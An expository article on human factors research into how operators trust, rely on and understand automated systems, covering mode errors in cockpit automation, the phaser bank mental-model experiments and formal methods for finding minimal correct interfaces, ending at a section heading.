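# Operators' understanding of automation, and whether AI must be transparent to be used well

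## Automation, reliance and mental models

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Most of it works most of the time, so the person in charge must repeatedly decide whether to accept a particular instruction or action. A driver faces this decision when a navigation app directs the car off a motorway that looks clear, and a nurse faces it when a monitor sounds an alarm over a patient who looks well. For more than forty years, researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with tools and machines) have tried to find out why people sometimes go along with a machine that is wrong and sometimes override one that is right. They disagree about the remedy, particularly about how much the operator (the person who uses, supervises or can override an automated system) has to understand about the system.

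### Four types of automation

The definition above comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, counted a system as automation if it does, wholly or partly, something that a human operator used to do or conceivably could do. The two definitions cover much the same machines. Parasuraman and his colleagues also sorted automation by the stage of work it takes over.

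Automation can gather information, analyse it, select decisions or carry out actions. In a car, tyre-pressure sensors gather information, the computer estimates the remaining range from the fuel level and recent consumption, a navigation app picks one route out of several, and cruise control works the throttle to hold a speed. A single product often combines several types of automation, and a driverless taxi combines all four.

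Each type can run at a low or a high level. For decisions and actions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-step scale, from a machine that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the human. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At step six, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, so an action that step five would have blocked can go through because the operator wasn't paying attention.

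The types also differ in how easily an operator can catch an error. A driver can check a tyre's pressure with a hand gauge, but checking a route requires knowing the traffic on roads the driver cannot see, and a driver who knew that would have little need for the app. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. In this case, the person who used to choose the route now judges the machine's choice, often with less information than the machine had.

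### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent (here a machine) will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation act or following its advice. Lee and See link trust to behaviour through a sequence they take from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use it, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

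Circumstances often prevent operators' reliance on automation from matching their trust in it. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. An overloaded operator may rely on a machine they doubt, while a confident one may work by hand even when they think the machine is good. This difference matters when interpreting experiments, because a questionnaire measures trust, whereas measuring reliance requires a record of which outputs people accepted and which they overrode. A display that raises trust scores may not have improved anyone's decisions.

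Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, supplied the usual terms for reliance that goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would help. Appropriate reliance means relying on the machine where that gives better results and not relying on it elsewhere. Reliance comes in degrees, but for a single yes-or-no decision the possibilities fit into four cells.

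| | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Appropriate reliance: a good action stands | Misuse: an error goes through |
| **Operator rejects** | Disuse: the operator throws away good help | Appropriate reliance: the operator stops an error |

Lee and See give examples of both relying too much on automation and relying too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the controllers' benefit. Some experimenters score correct use and correct rejection separately. One example is a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which appears in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on what the US military would need from AI systems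 that work alongside people. They counted how often participants correctly used a software agent and how often they correctly rejected it. A display can improve one of these figures without changing the other.

Disuse commonly starts with false alarms, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a monitor catches 99 per cent of real faults and sounds falsely in only 1 per cent of healthy cases, and one case in a thousand is a real fault. In 100,000 cases, the monitor catches 99 of the 100 faults, but it also sounds in about 999 of the 99,900 healthy cases. About ten in eleven alarms are therefore false, despite the monitor's low error rates. An operator who starts to ignore the alarms is right that most of them are false, but will sooner or later ignore a real one.

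Parasuraman and Riley also attribute misuse to the operator's workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and how conspicuous the indicators of its state are. Reliability can lead to misuse because people become complacent and check a machine too little when it is usually right. Parasuraman and Riley use the term "abuse" for designers and managers automating whatever they can without regard to the effect on human performance, which leaves the operator to do whatever remains. Abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so the bad outcomes in the table are not necessarily the operator's fault.

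A further reason is that the cells describe outcomes, which the operator learns only afterwards. If an instrument gives one wrong reading in ten thousand, and nothing distinguishes that reading from the rest, an operator who accepts it is following a sensible policy but still ends up in the misuse cell. Rejecting a wrong instruction helps only if the operator has a better alternative.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Good calibration alone does not ensure that an operator uses a machine well. Suppose a machine gives 100 instructions, 90 of them right, and that overriding a wrong instruction always gives a good result, while overriding a right one gives a bad result. An operator who accepts everything gets 90 good results.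 Another operator knows that the machine is right nine times in ten, and so accepts 90 instructions picked at random. On average, 81 of those are right, and only one of the ten rejected instructions is wrong, so this operator gets 82 good results. To do better than 90, an operator has to override more wrong instructions than right ones, which requires some sign of which instructions are likely to be wrong.

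Lee and See use two terms for this finer matching. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and functional specificity is how much a person's trust varies between the machine's functions or modes. Much of the argument over transparency is about where the operator should get signs of the machine's capability.

### Mental models

An operator's mental model is their internal picture of a system, which they use to explain and predict its behaviour. Rouse and Morris (1985), in *On Looking into the Black Box*, found that the literature used the term widely but rarely defined it explicitly. They defined a mental model by its function, as whatever lets a person describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it works and what it is doing, and predict what it will do next. They worried that the term would expand to cover all knowledge, in which case research would establish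 only that "humans have to know something in order to perform their tasks". They admitted that their own definition did not fully remove this danger.

The National Research Council's *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* (1987) reserves the term "mental model" for knowledge of a system's components, how they connect and what goes on inside. A person can "run" such a model mentally to try out an action before taking it. People can use a system with much less knowledge than this. Many users of the Michigan Terminal System, a mainframe operating system, printed their files by memorising two lines of near-nonsense commands with a gap for the file's name. They could print, but they could not work out from those commands how to do a new task, or explain a printout that came out wrong.

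Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, distinguished the designer's conception of a system (the Design Model), the user's conception of it (the User's Model), and the System Image, which consists of the controls, displays, manuals and error messages that the user encounters. Because designers cannot pass their model directly to users, users have to build their own from the System Image. If that image is misleading, their model will be too.

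Norman's own refrigerator had two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", so the obvious User's Model was one control per compartment. Norman suspected that it really had one cooling unit and one thermostat, with one control setting the thermostat and the other dividing the cold air between the compartments. In that design, an adjustment meant for one compartment also affects the other. According to the instruction plate, the temperatures needed 24 hours to settle, so working out the design by trial and error was nearly impossible. Norman thought a sentence or two about the mechanism would have made the controls workable.

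Yet Norman also thought that conceptual models are probably important only during learning and troubleshooting, and that experts can usually do without them. This makes them a temporary aid for someone typing letters, but they may stay important for someone supervising reliable automation, whose job is mostly to deal with trouble.

### Situation awareness

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on, which a person can fail to do even with an excellent mental model of the machine. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988, and the National Academies follow it. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Unlike a mental model, which is fairly stable, situation awareness needs constant updating.

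Suppose a driver is using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, and the car approaches a stationary lorry. Perceiving means seeing the gap shrink, comprehending means realising that the car is not braking for the lorry, and projecting means foreseeing the collision. A driver who does not know that some of these systems disregard stationary vehicles may see the gap shrink and assume that the car is about to brake. Another driver knows about this limit but is looking at a phone. Better training might save the first driver but would do little for the second. Automation can itself erode the awareness and skill that a person would need to take over, which engineers and psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem.

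### Four meanings of transparency

Transparency means giving the operator usable information about a system's state, reasoning, plans or limits. These are four different things, and people who call for transparency often do not specify which of them they want. (The National Academies list further senses, such as openness about organisations or about data, which bear less directly on an operator at work.)

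Take again the navigation app that directs a driver off the motorway. It can display its current state, for instance that it has a satellite fix and is set to avoid toll roads. It can display its reasoning, such as that a crash ahead has added 25 minutes to the motorway route. It can display its plans, which are to follow a side road for six kilometres and rejoin the motorway at the next junction. Or it can display its reliability and limits, such as that it has sparse traffic data for side roads and no information about low bridges.

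Operators can be told a system's state, its reasoning or its limits without being told the others. Norman's later essay *Design as Communication* discusses the greyed-out menu item, which shows that a command exists but is currently unavailable. It doesn't show why, or what the user could do to make the command available. Norman concluded that people need reasons as well as methods. But reasoning without limits can do harm too. The driver of a tall van may read that a detour avoids a crash, find this convincing, and follow the detour to a bridge that is too low for the van.

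The National Academies distinguish display transparency from explainability by timing. Display transparency gives operators a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, as part of their situation awareness. Explainability gives them an understanding, in retrospect, of the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation. The committee thinks that in fast-moving work, explanations mainly improve the operator's mental model for later occasions, while decisions in the moment depend on the display. When there is time to read and think, both may affect the decision directly. The committee also found that studies of transparency vary widely in the information they show participants. A result in favour of "transparency" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the participants saw and when.

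### Four views of what operators must understand

Some researchers hold that operators must know how the machine works, because they need a mental model of its workings to decide what to do when the procedures don't cover a situation. Others hold that operators need to know only the distinctions their task requires, such as those that help them avoid mode errors, in which a person acts as though the machine were in one mode when it is in another. Lee and See argue that trust matched to the automation's capabilities can guide reliance when the automation is so complex that understanding it completely is impractical. Other researchers hold that automation must behave like a team member, keeping operators informed of its goals and plans and staying predictable enough for them to coordinate with it.

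These positions overlap, and a designer could draw on all of them. They differ on whether knowing the mechanism gives an operator anything that a good description of the machine's behaviour would not, and on whether a well-founded sense of when the machine can handle a situation could replace either. They also differ on who is responsible: teaching operators the mechanism leaves much of the work to training, while requiring the machine to be a good team member leaves it to the builders. The kind of transparency given priority differs too: reasoning for those who want operators to know the mechanism, current state for those who start from the task, reliability and limits for those who start from trust, and plans for those who start from teamwork.

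The disagreement is greatest over conditions that nobody prepared for. Those who favor teaching operators how the machine works expect that knowledge to help them find a solution. If trust matters most, a warning that the machine is outside its reliable range should work about as well, at least for deciding whether to take over, though it wouldn't help the operator decide what to do next.

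## The view that operators must know how the machine works

Those who want operators to know how a machine works are concerned mainly with situations that its written procedures don't cover. An operator who knows which part feeds which can trace the effects of a fault and work out a new procedure on the spot. Automation strengthens the argument because it handles the routine cases and leaves the operator mostly with the unusual ones.

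The opposite intuition, that people can use a machine without knowing how it works, is equally strong. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, pointed out that very few people know how the telephone system works, yet almost anyone can dial an overseas call. Some makers of word processors had apparently left all explanation of how the machines worked out of their manuals. Their customers mostly managed, although many of their errors seemed to come from not having that information. Kieras and Bovair tested when such knowledge helps, using a machine that nobody had used before.

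### The phaser bank experiments

The machine was a small control panel with a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and the goal was to make one of the lights flash. Forty people learned ten procedures for it, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first learned that the panel fired the "phaser bank", a weapon on the starship *Enterprise* in the television series *Star Trek*. They read that power flows from the ship to an energy booster, from the booster to a main and a secondary accumulator, and from the accumulator chosen with the selector to the phaser bank. They studied a diagram of these connections and had to pass a quiz on it before starting the procedures, which were the same for both groups.

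Someone who knows the diagram can derive many of the steps. Suppose the instruction is to fire from the main accumulator, and the booster's light comes on but the main accumulator's does not. Power is reaching the booster, so the fault is probably in the main accumulator. The secondary accumulator draws on the same booster and may still work, so the operator should turn the selector to it and press its button. If the booster's light stays dark, neither accumulator can be getting power, and there is no point in trying either. The rote group learned these two procedures as unrelated sequences of switch movements.

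| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct procedures, all three tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct procedures after one week | 78% | 71% |
| Short-cuts taken where one existed, after one week | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

The short-cuts show the diagram's benefit most clearly. Kieras and Bovair deliberately put needless steps into some procedures, such as trying to fire when the lights already showed that firing was impossible. People who knew what the lights meant could skip those steps. The model group's advantage in learning time was also concentrated in the procedures that the diagram helped explain. The rote group took two to three times as long as the model group to learn the procedures that introduced a failed accumulator.

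Learning the diagram took an average of 1,141 seconds, however, and saved only about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so it didn't shorten the training overall. It also didn't help with every malfunction. In one, the main accumulator's light was on but the phaser bank was dead. Both accumulators feed the same phaser bank, so switching to the other one could not help, but 80 per cent of the model group and 90 per cent of the rote group tried it at first. After a week, the model group handled this case correctly 11 per cent of the time and the rote group 21 per cent. People in both groups seemed to have settled on a simple rule of trying the other accumulator before giving up. The model group also failed more often to press the firing button because they had wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This accounted for 28 per cent of the group's 174 classified errors, or about 49,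 compared with about 15 errors in the rote group.

In a second experiment, Kieras and Bovair gave ten people no procedures and asked them to work out how to operate the panel while thinking aloud. The five who had learned the model needed an average of 7.4 actions for their first success, which required at least seven. Four of the five who had not learned it began with an easier procedure that required only five actions, but they needed 26. On the first run through the malfunctions, the rote group averaged 23.1 actions per situation, compared with 9.2 for the model group. By their last runs, both groups averaged a little over eight. The rote group had eventually learned just as well by trial and error, on a panel where mistakes had no consequences.

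### Which knowledge helps

Kieras and Bovair concluded that a model of a device, however deep, helps only if the operator can use it to infer the steps for operating the device. A model that meets this condition can be quite superficial.

In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras (1984) separated the effect of knowing which control governs which path of power from the effect of the *Star Trek* story. Thirty people made one attempt at each of the ten situations. Some had learned the connections, either with the story or with neutral names such as "pulser". Others had read about the physics of phasers, including dilithium crystals and "energon rings", but nothing about the controls, and a last group had read nothing about how the device worked. People who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions, with or without the story, compared with 21.0 for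 those who didn't. The physics readers did somewhat better than those who had read nothing (17.7 against 24.3), but with five people in each group the effect of the story was not statistically significant.

Kieras also wrote a computer program that represented the diagram as a list of statements, along with general rules for tracing power and setting controls to route it. The program could work out the procedures from these alone. It also predicted where people would pause between actions, based on how much inference each step needed, and the predictions fitted the participants' timings. This makes the claim that operators must "understand the machine" more exact, since the knowledge they need is whatever lets them infer the procedures. By this standard, knowing what moves the throttles, and when, could matter a great deal to a pilot at the controls, while a course on the thermodynamics of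 jet engines would do little.

### Modes that change without a command

Cockpit automation is harder to follow than the phaser bank, which did nothing until someone touched it, because it has many modes and can switch between them by itself. A mode is a machine state that determines how the machine behaves and responds to a given input. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a set of papers for NASA, describe an airliner in which pilots enter either a vertical speed or an angle of descent in the same display window. A vertical speed of 2,500 feet per minute and an angle of 2.5 degrees look almost the same in that window. A pilot who means to enter the angle while the window is set to vertical speed makes a mode error, and the aircraft descends much more steeply than intended.

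Psychologists first studied mode errors in devices such as word processors, which act only when the user does something. A flight management system is a set of computers and controls that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route. Pilots either enter a whole flight path on a keypad or set single targets, such as an altitude or heading, on a separate panel. The Boeing 737-300, which Sarter and Woods studied, had at least five ways of changing altitude.

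The system changes mode when a pilot selects a new one or when the aircraft reaches a target, such as a chosen altitude. It can also change mode to keep the aircraft within safe limits. If a pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a very steep climb, holding that rate slows the aircraft. Once the airspeed leaves the permitted range, the system switches to level change mode, which maintains a safe airspeed. The rate of climb may then change sharply, although nobody has touched a control. A pilot who doesn't know that the system can change mode in this way has no reason to check whether it has.

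Sarter and Woods use "mode awareness" to mean the ability to track and anticipate what the automation does. Pilots who lose it may press the wrong button, as people do with word processors. They may also fail to act when the automation does something they don't want.

They asked 737-300 pilots at one airline about times when the system had surprised them. Of 887 pilots, 135 replied. Twenty-eight reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded, and another 38 concerned the logic of the vertical navigation mode, which calculates climbs and descents. In one of these, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control kept them at 29,000 and they never changed the figure in the computer. Although every relevant function was on, the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have begun to descend, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the crew found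 the cause and started the descent, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path.

The human factors researcher Earl Wiener is known for three questions that pilots ask about such automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) extended the list with remarks from their own studies, including "How did I get into this mode?" Answering these questions takes explanations and predictions, much the same things that Rouse and Morris expect a mental model to supply. The pilots who asked them could fly the aircraft well. In surveys of Boeing 757 pilots that Wiener published in 1989, about 55 per cent of those with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 per cent agreed that it had modes and features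 they didn't understand.

### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Surveys reveal only the problems pilots have noticed, so Sarter and Woods designed a simulated flight around the difficulties they had collected. Twenty airline pilots each flew it alone, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in a 737-300 training simulator, which took about 60 minutes. Fourteen had flown the aircraft for an airline and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six had nearly finished training on it. An instructor played both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer sat behind, took notes and introduced failures.

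The flight tested three things. Routine tasks, such as changing the route or entering a holding pattern, tested basic proficiency. Other tasks tested whether pilots knew how the system behaves in different situations, such as when it loses a radio signal during an approach. A third group tested mode awareness, often by asking what the mode display would show next. The researchers presented some tasks as events in the simulator and others as questions in quiet moments.

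The routine tasks caused few problems: on each of those that Sarter and Woods list, fewer than six pilots had any difficulty. But on seven other tasks, more than 14 of the 20 fell short. One of these was a question just before takeoff about how the pilot would abort the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottles on. (Autothrottles are the part of the automation that moves the throttle levers.)

During a takeoff, the autothrottles push the levers forward to takeoff thrust and keep driving them there until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. They then enter a mode called throttle hold, in which the levers stay where they are and the pilot can move them by hand. A pilot who wants to stop at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottles. If the pilot only pulls the levers back and lets go, the autothrottles will push them forward again, adding thrust while the pilot is trying to stop.

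Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottles. They said they would pull the throttles back, use reverse thrust and brake by hand. When the researchers asked directly about the missing step, three realised they had left it out. Two more were unsure and said they would hold the levers back "just in case". Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who didn't expect the levers to move would hold them back. Four pilots gave the right answer at once, but one of them thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

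Other answers had similar gaps. Only five pilots named both main mode indications that appear during takeoff. When asked how they would leave the automatic approach mode after the aircraft had locked on to the radio beams leading to the runway, three knew all three methods and seven knew none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work. A pilot might need to leave this mode quickly if air traffic control orders a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft.

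At about 3,000 feet, the researchers also cut off the beam that guides the descent. The display signalled the failure by removing some of its symbols, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. About half the pilots knew what the failure meant for the aircraft at that height. Only 15 per cent knew that below 1,500 feet the same failure would disconnect the autopilots.

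Experience helped less than one might expect. The 14 experienced pilots were clearly better on three tasks, and they seldom forgot to switch on a mode after entering new targets, whereas five of the six trainees forgot at least once. One of the three tasks was to fly outwards along a line from a radio beacon. The navigation mode can only steer towards a waypoint, so to use it a pilot must create one further out along the line. None of the trainees realised this, and half of the experienced pilots had trouble too. But nearly all of the experienced pilots preferred a different mode, which was quicker and needed no extra waypoint. Sarter and Woods found that pilots generally stay with a few methods they know well, which is sensible but means they rarely encounter the parts of the system they don't understand.

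### Weak feedback and inert knowledge

The takeoff question shows how a wrong model can last for years. A pilot may believe that pulling the throttles back always cuts the thrust. This belief causes no mistakes on a normal takeoff, because the pilot has no reason to pull them back below 64 knots. It leads to a mistake only in a rare emergency. "I never knew that I did not know this," one participant told the researchers afterwards.

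More informative displays could expose some of these errors in ordinary flying. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that after people give an automated machine a command, they can update their model of it only from its feedback. If the display barely shows a mode change, the pilot loses track of what the aircraft is doing and also misses a chance to learn when such changes happen.

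Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, for example when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. By then crews may have little time to recover, and in some accidents they did not have enough. Woods and Sarter concluded that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an immediate command, the user's understanding of it has gaps, and feedback is weak.

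Norman mainly emphasized feedback. He compared a captain who hands control to an autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. If the aircraft slowly becomes unbalanced, the autopilot silently corrects for it until it no longer can. The first officer would probably mention having to correct more and more, and both would look for the cause. Norman drew on a real incident in which an airliner was losing fuel from one wing. The autopilot kept the plane level by turning the control wheel in plain view, but no one noticed until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel reading.

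This incident casts some doubt on the view that operators mainly need to know the mechanism. The crew could learn something from the wheel's position only if they looked at it, and knowing how an autopilot keeps an aircraft level would not by itself have made them look. But feedback is of little use to someone who can't interpret it. When a display shows "throttle hold", pilots have to know what that mode does to realize that they can now move the levers by hand.

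The three pilots who remembered the autothrottles only when prompted understood how the system worked during takeoff, but had not applied this knowledge to the abort. Sarter and Woods call this "inert knowledge", which a person can recite but does not use when the situation calls for it. They propose teaching facts together with the circumstances in which they matter. After a lecture on autothrottle modes, a pilot might pass a test on them and still leave the autothrottles connected during an abort. Practising an abort at 40 knots would link knowledge of the modes to the act of disconnecting the autothrottles.

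### Would a better model have helped?

Sarter and Woods's study is good evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in their knowledge of the automation, but weaker evidence that filling those gaps would make them perform better. It included only 20 pilots, all volunteers on one type of aircraft, and had no comparison group that had learned a better model of the automation beforehand. Several of the worst results came from answers to questions, and a pilot who leaves out a step when describing a procedure might still carry it out in the cockpit.

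It is also hard to tell whether poor performance comes from a faulty mental model or from something else. Rouse and Morris cautioned that such experiments give only indirect evidence about people's models, because perception and the way people carry out their responses also affect the results. The pilots who were slow to see that the descent beam had gone may have known exactly what its loss would mean. They had trouble noticing that a few symbols had vanished from a crowded display.

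One pilot would have disconnected the autothrottles without knowing why. In that emergency, this pilot would have done as well as the three who understood the reason, and better than the 16 who left the step out. A line in the checklist could protect every pilot in the same way. Someone who favours teaching the mechanism can answer that a rule protects only against the case it describes. Knowing that the autothrottles drive the levers below 64 knots would also help a pilot who had to reduce thrust at that stage for some other reason. How useful this knowledge is depends on how often such cases arise, which the study did not measure.

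The phaser experiments had a comparison group, but a later study with the same kind of panel had the opposite result. For a doctoral dissertation, *Communicating expertise in system operation and fault diagnosis to non-experts*, Staderman (2003) gave 50 students an on-screen version of the panel and a list of seven procedures, and they had to find the one that worked on each trial. Ten students saw only the panel, ten saw the panel with the diagram below it, and the other three groups had different aids, such as arrows pointing to the next step. Contrary to Staderman's expectation, the students with the diagram did worse than those with the panel alone. They made an average of 3.28 wrong tries per trial and took 34.2 seconds, compared with 2.55 wrong tries and 25.6 seconds for the panel-only group.

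The statistical case for this difference is weaker than it looks, because Staderman analysed 250 trials in each group as though they were independent when they came from only ten people. A couple of slow or confused students could account for much of the gap. Still, the result shows no sign of the benefit that Kieras and Bovair found.

Staderman suggested that the task may have been too easy to need a model. Students could go down the list until something worked, and many did. The diagram also cluttered the screen. Another possible reason is that the diagram did not explain some of the procedures. Two of them required the student to select one accumulator and then press the firing button for the other, which according to the diagram should do nothing. Two others had exactly the same steps as the normal procedures. No one could have inferred from the diagram when these would work, so it did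 not meet the condition that Kieras and Bovair had set for a useful model.

Defenders of mental models can reply that the benefit appears in novel situations, so repeated trials with a list of procedures are the wrong test. Kieras and Bovair's results support this to a degree. Their model group had a large advantage when people first met the malfunctions, though it disappeared after two more runs, and a pilot may meet a given malfunction only once. But every fault in those experiments lay in a component that the diagram showed, and the diagram was small, complete and correct. The experiments did not test how people cope with a fault that their model leaves out, which is the case that the argument for understanding relies on most. A flight management system is also far too complicated for any pilot to memorize a complete diagram of it.

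People's models tend to decay as well. In his 1983 essay *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman noted that mental models are incomplete, that people have little ability to "run" them, and that people forget details they haven't used for some time. Operators are especially likely to forget a model meant for rare emergencies, since they hardly ever use the parts that matter. Sarter and Woods therefore wanted pilots to keep learning about the automation after qualifying, with regular chances to try unusual situations safely. The training managers they spoke to also wanted pilots to have more time to explore the system. But airlines were under pressure to shorten training, and the managers said they had to rely on teaching recipes more than anyone liked.

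## The view that operators need only what their task requires

No cockpit display shows everything a flight management system can do. In *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* (2002), Heymann and Degani treat this as normal for every interface. They point out that a designer could remove every ambiguity by showing the user the whole machine, but the display and the manual would then be too large for anyone to use. Designers therefore always leave something out, and they have to decide which omissions are safe.

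Heymann and Degani want an interface to be correct, meaning that a user who relies on it can carry out the specified tasks without error. They also want it to be succinct, meaning that the user must track as few states and events as possible. They consider only what information the display gives and when, not what it looks like.

Kieras concluded that knowledge of a device is useful only if it lets people infer the procedures for operating it. Heymann and Degani later offered a way to calculate the least a user must know to do a given task with a given machine. The calculation includes the machine's inner workings only where they affect the task.

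### Four elements and three faults

The calculation starts from a description of the machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. Some events are user actions, such as pressing a button, and others happen automatically. The calculation also needs a description of the task, which Heymann and Degani provide by sorting the machine's states into groups they call specification classes. The user must always be able to tell which class the machine is in and which one it is about to enter, but can ignore differences within a class unless they affect what happens later.

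The other two elements are the interface and the user model. The interface consists of the controls and a display, which typically shows some automatic events, groups others and omits the rest. The user model is the description of the machine that the display, the manual and the training give the user. Engineers can write it down and inspect it, unlike the mental model in a particular person's head.

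Heymann and Degani take the machine and the task as given and check the interface and the user model against them. They run the machine and the user model side by side through every possible sequence of events. In their work on such checks, they look for three faults:

- In an error state, the user model puts the machine in the wrong class, as when a washing machine's panel reads "rinse" during the spin.
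- In a restricting state, the user can trigger a change that the user model leaves out. Pressing the temperature button might also cancel the programme, although neither the panel nor the manual mentions it.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes a change that the machine won't make. The manual might say that the door opens in the middle of a wash, when in fact it stays locked.

### An eight-state transmission

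Heymann and Degani's main example is a simplified vehicle transmission with three speeds, Low, Medium and High. The driver pushes a lever up for a higher speed and down for a lower one. Within each speed, the transmission also shifts automatically between "torque modes", depending on factors such as the throttle and engine speed. The modes are L1, L2 and L3 in Low, M1 and M2 in Medium, and H1, H2 and H3 in High. The vehicle starts in L1, one of eight possible states. The driver's task is to know which speed the transmission is in and which speed it will enter when the lever moves. The driver doesn't need to know the torque mode for its own sake.

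The obvious display has three modes, one for each speed. It works well in Medium and High, where a given movement of the lever always leads to the same speed. It fails in Low, because pushing the lever up from L1 or L2 leads to Medium, but pushing it up from L3 leads to High. A driver who sees only "Low" can't predict which speed will follow.

Pushing the lever up from Low can lead to either Medium or High, so Heymann and Degani try a display that splits Low into two modes. Pushing the lever up should lead to Medium from Low-1 and to High from Low-2. The display also reports automatic shifts, and an automatic up-shift moves the user model from Low-1 to Low-2.

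Suppose the vehicle starts in L1 and shifts up automatically once. The transmission is now in L2, but the user model has moved to Low-2, so the driver expects pushing the lever up to lead to High. The driver pushes it up, and the transmission enters M1. The machine is now in Medium while the user model is in High, an error state that Heymann and Degani write as (M1, High) and that takes only two events to reach. The split fails because the transmission needs two automatic up-shifts to get from L1 to L3, but the user model changes mode after the first.

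### Which states the driver must tell apart

A designer could go on trying displays like this and checking each one, but might never find a correct one, or might settle for one that is more complicated than necessary. Heymann and Degani instead work out which states the user can safely treat as the same. They call two such states compatible. Two states are compatible if they belong to the same class and if any sequence of events that can happen in both leads to the same class from either. In notation, states *p* and *q* are compatible if and only if:

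1. class(*p*) = class(*q*); and
2. for every sequence of events *s* for which *p* –*s*→ *p′* and *q* –*s*→ *q′* are both defined, class(*p′*) = class(*q′*).

Sequences can be any length, so they can't all be checked individually, but it is enough to look one event ahead, repeatedly. A pair of states fails if the two are in different classes, or if a single event leads from them to a pair that has already failed. When a complete round produces no new failures, all the remaining pairs are compatible.

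The eight states form 28 pairs. Twenty-one combine states from different speeds and fail immediately. The other seven take a little more work to check.

| Pair | What happens next | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L1 and L3 | Lever up leads to Medium from L1 but to High from L3 | Fails in round one |
| L2 and L3 | Lever up leads to Medium from L2 but to High from L3 | Fails in round one |
| L1 and L2 | An automatic up-shift leads to L2 and L3, a pair that has failed | Fails in round two |
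| M1 and M2 | Lever up leads to High from both, and lever down to Low | Compatible |
| H1 and H2, H1 and H3, H2 and H3 | Automatic shifts stay within High, and lever down leads to Medium from all three | Compatible |

Pushing the lever up leads to Medium from both L1 and L2, but the driver still needs to know which of them the transmission is in. Otherwise, the driver won't be able to tell L2 from L3 after one more automatic up-shift, when the difference matters.

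The driver can therefore treat M1 and M2 as one mode and the three High states as another, but must distinguish all three Low states. The smallest correct user model has five states: L1, L2, L3, Medium and High. The display must show automatic shifts within Low but can omit those within Medium and High. For some machines the procedure gives several equally small models, and the designer can choose among them on other grounds.

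In a 2007 paper, Heymann and Degani added the condition that compatible states must offer the user the same actions. Without it, the procedure could merge a state in which a button works with one in which it does nothing, and the user would not know whether the button would work.

The minimum of five also depends on how the engineers describe the machine's events. Here they count every automatic up-shift as the same event. If the designer added a lamp that was lit only in L3, the driver could treat L1 and L2 as one mode, and four modes would be enough. The lever would lead to Medium when the lamp was off and to High when it was on. The driver would know less about how the transmission works but could still predict it perfectly.

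### What training cannot repair

Suppose a driver has memorised the full diagram of all eight states but has only the three-mode display. The driver understands how the transmission works but still can't tell whether it is in L2 or L3. They know that pushing the lever could have different results depending on the state, but they can't predict which result they will get.

Degani and Heymann analysed a more dangerous case of this kind in a 2002 paper on checking interfaces. In the autopilot they studied, entering the same new altitude can make the aircraft either descend to that altitude or climb indefinitely, depending on how it compares with a reference altitude stored in the autopilot. The cockpit doesn't display the reference altitude, so even a pilot who knows this rule can't apply it.

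Lessons could have filled the gaps in pilots' knowledge that Sarter and Woods found, but they cannot fix an interface that leaves out a distinction the task requires. They can only warn pilots to be careful or teach them a way round the problem, such as noting the reference altitude themselves. More training is a poor remedy for such an interface, and it is unfair to blame pilots for an inadequate mental model.

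Conversely, if an interface is correct for a task, an operator can do that task without knowing anything the interface leaves out. Learning about M1 and M2 would not help the driver with the five-state display do this task.

### Searching for surprises by computer

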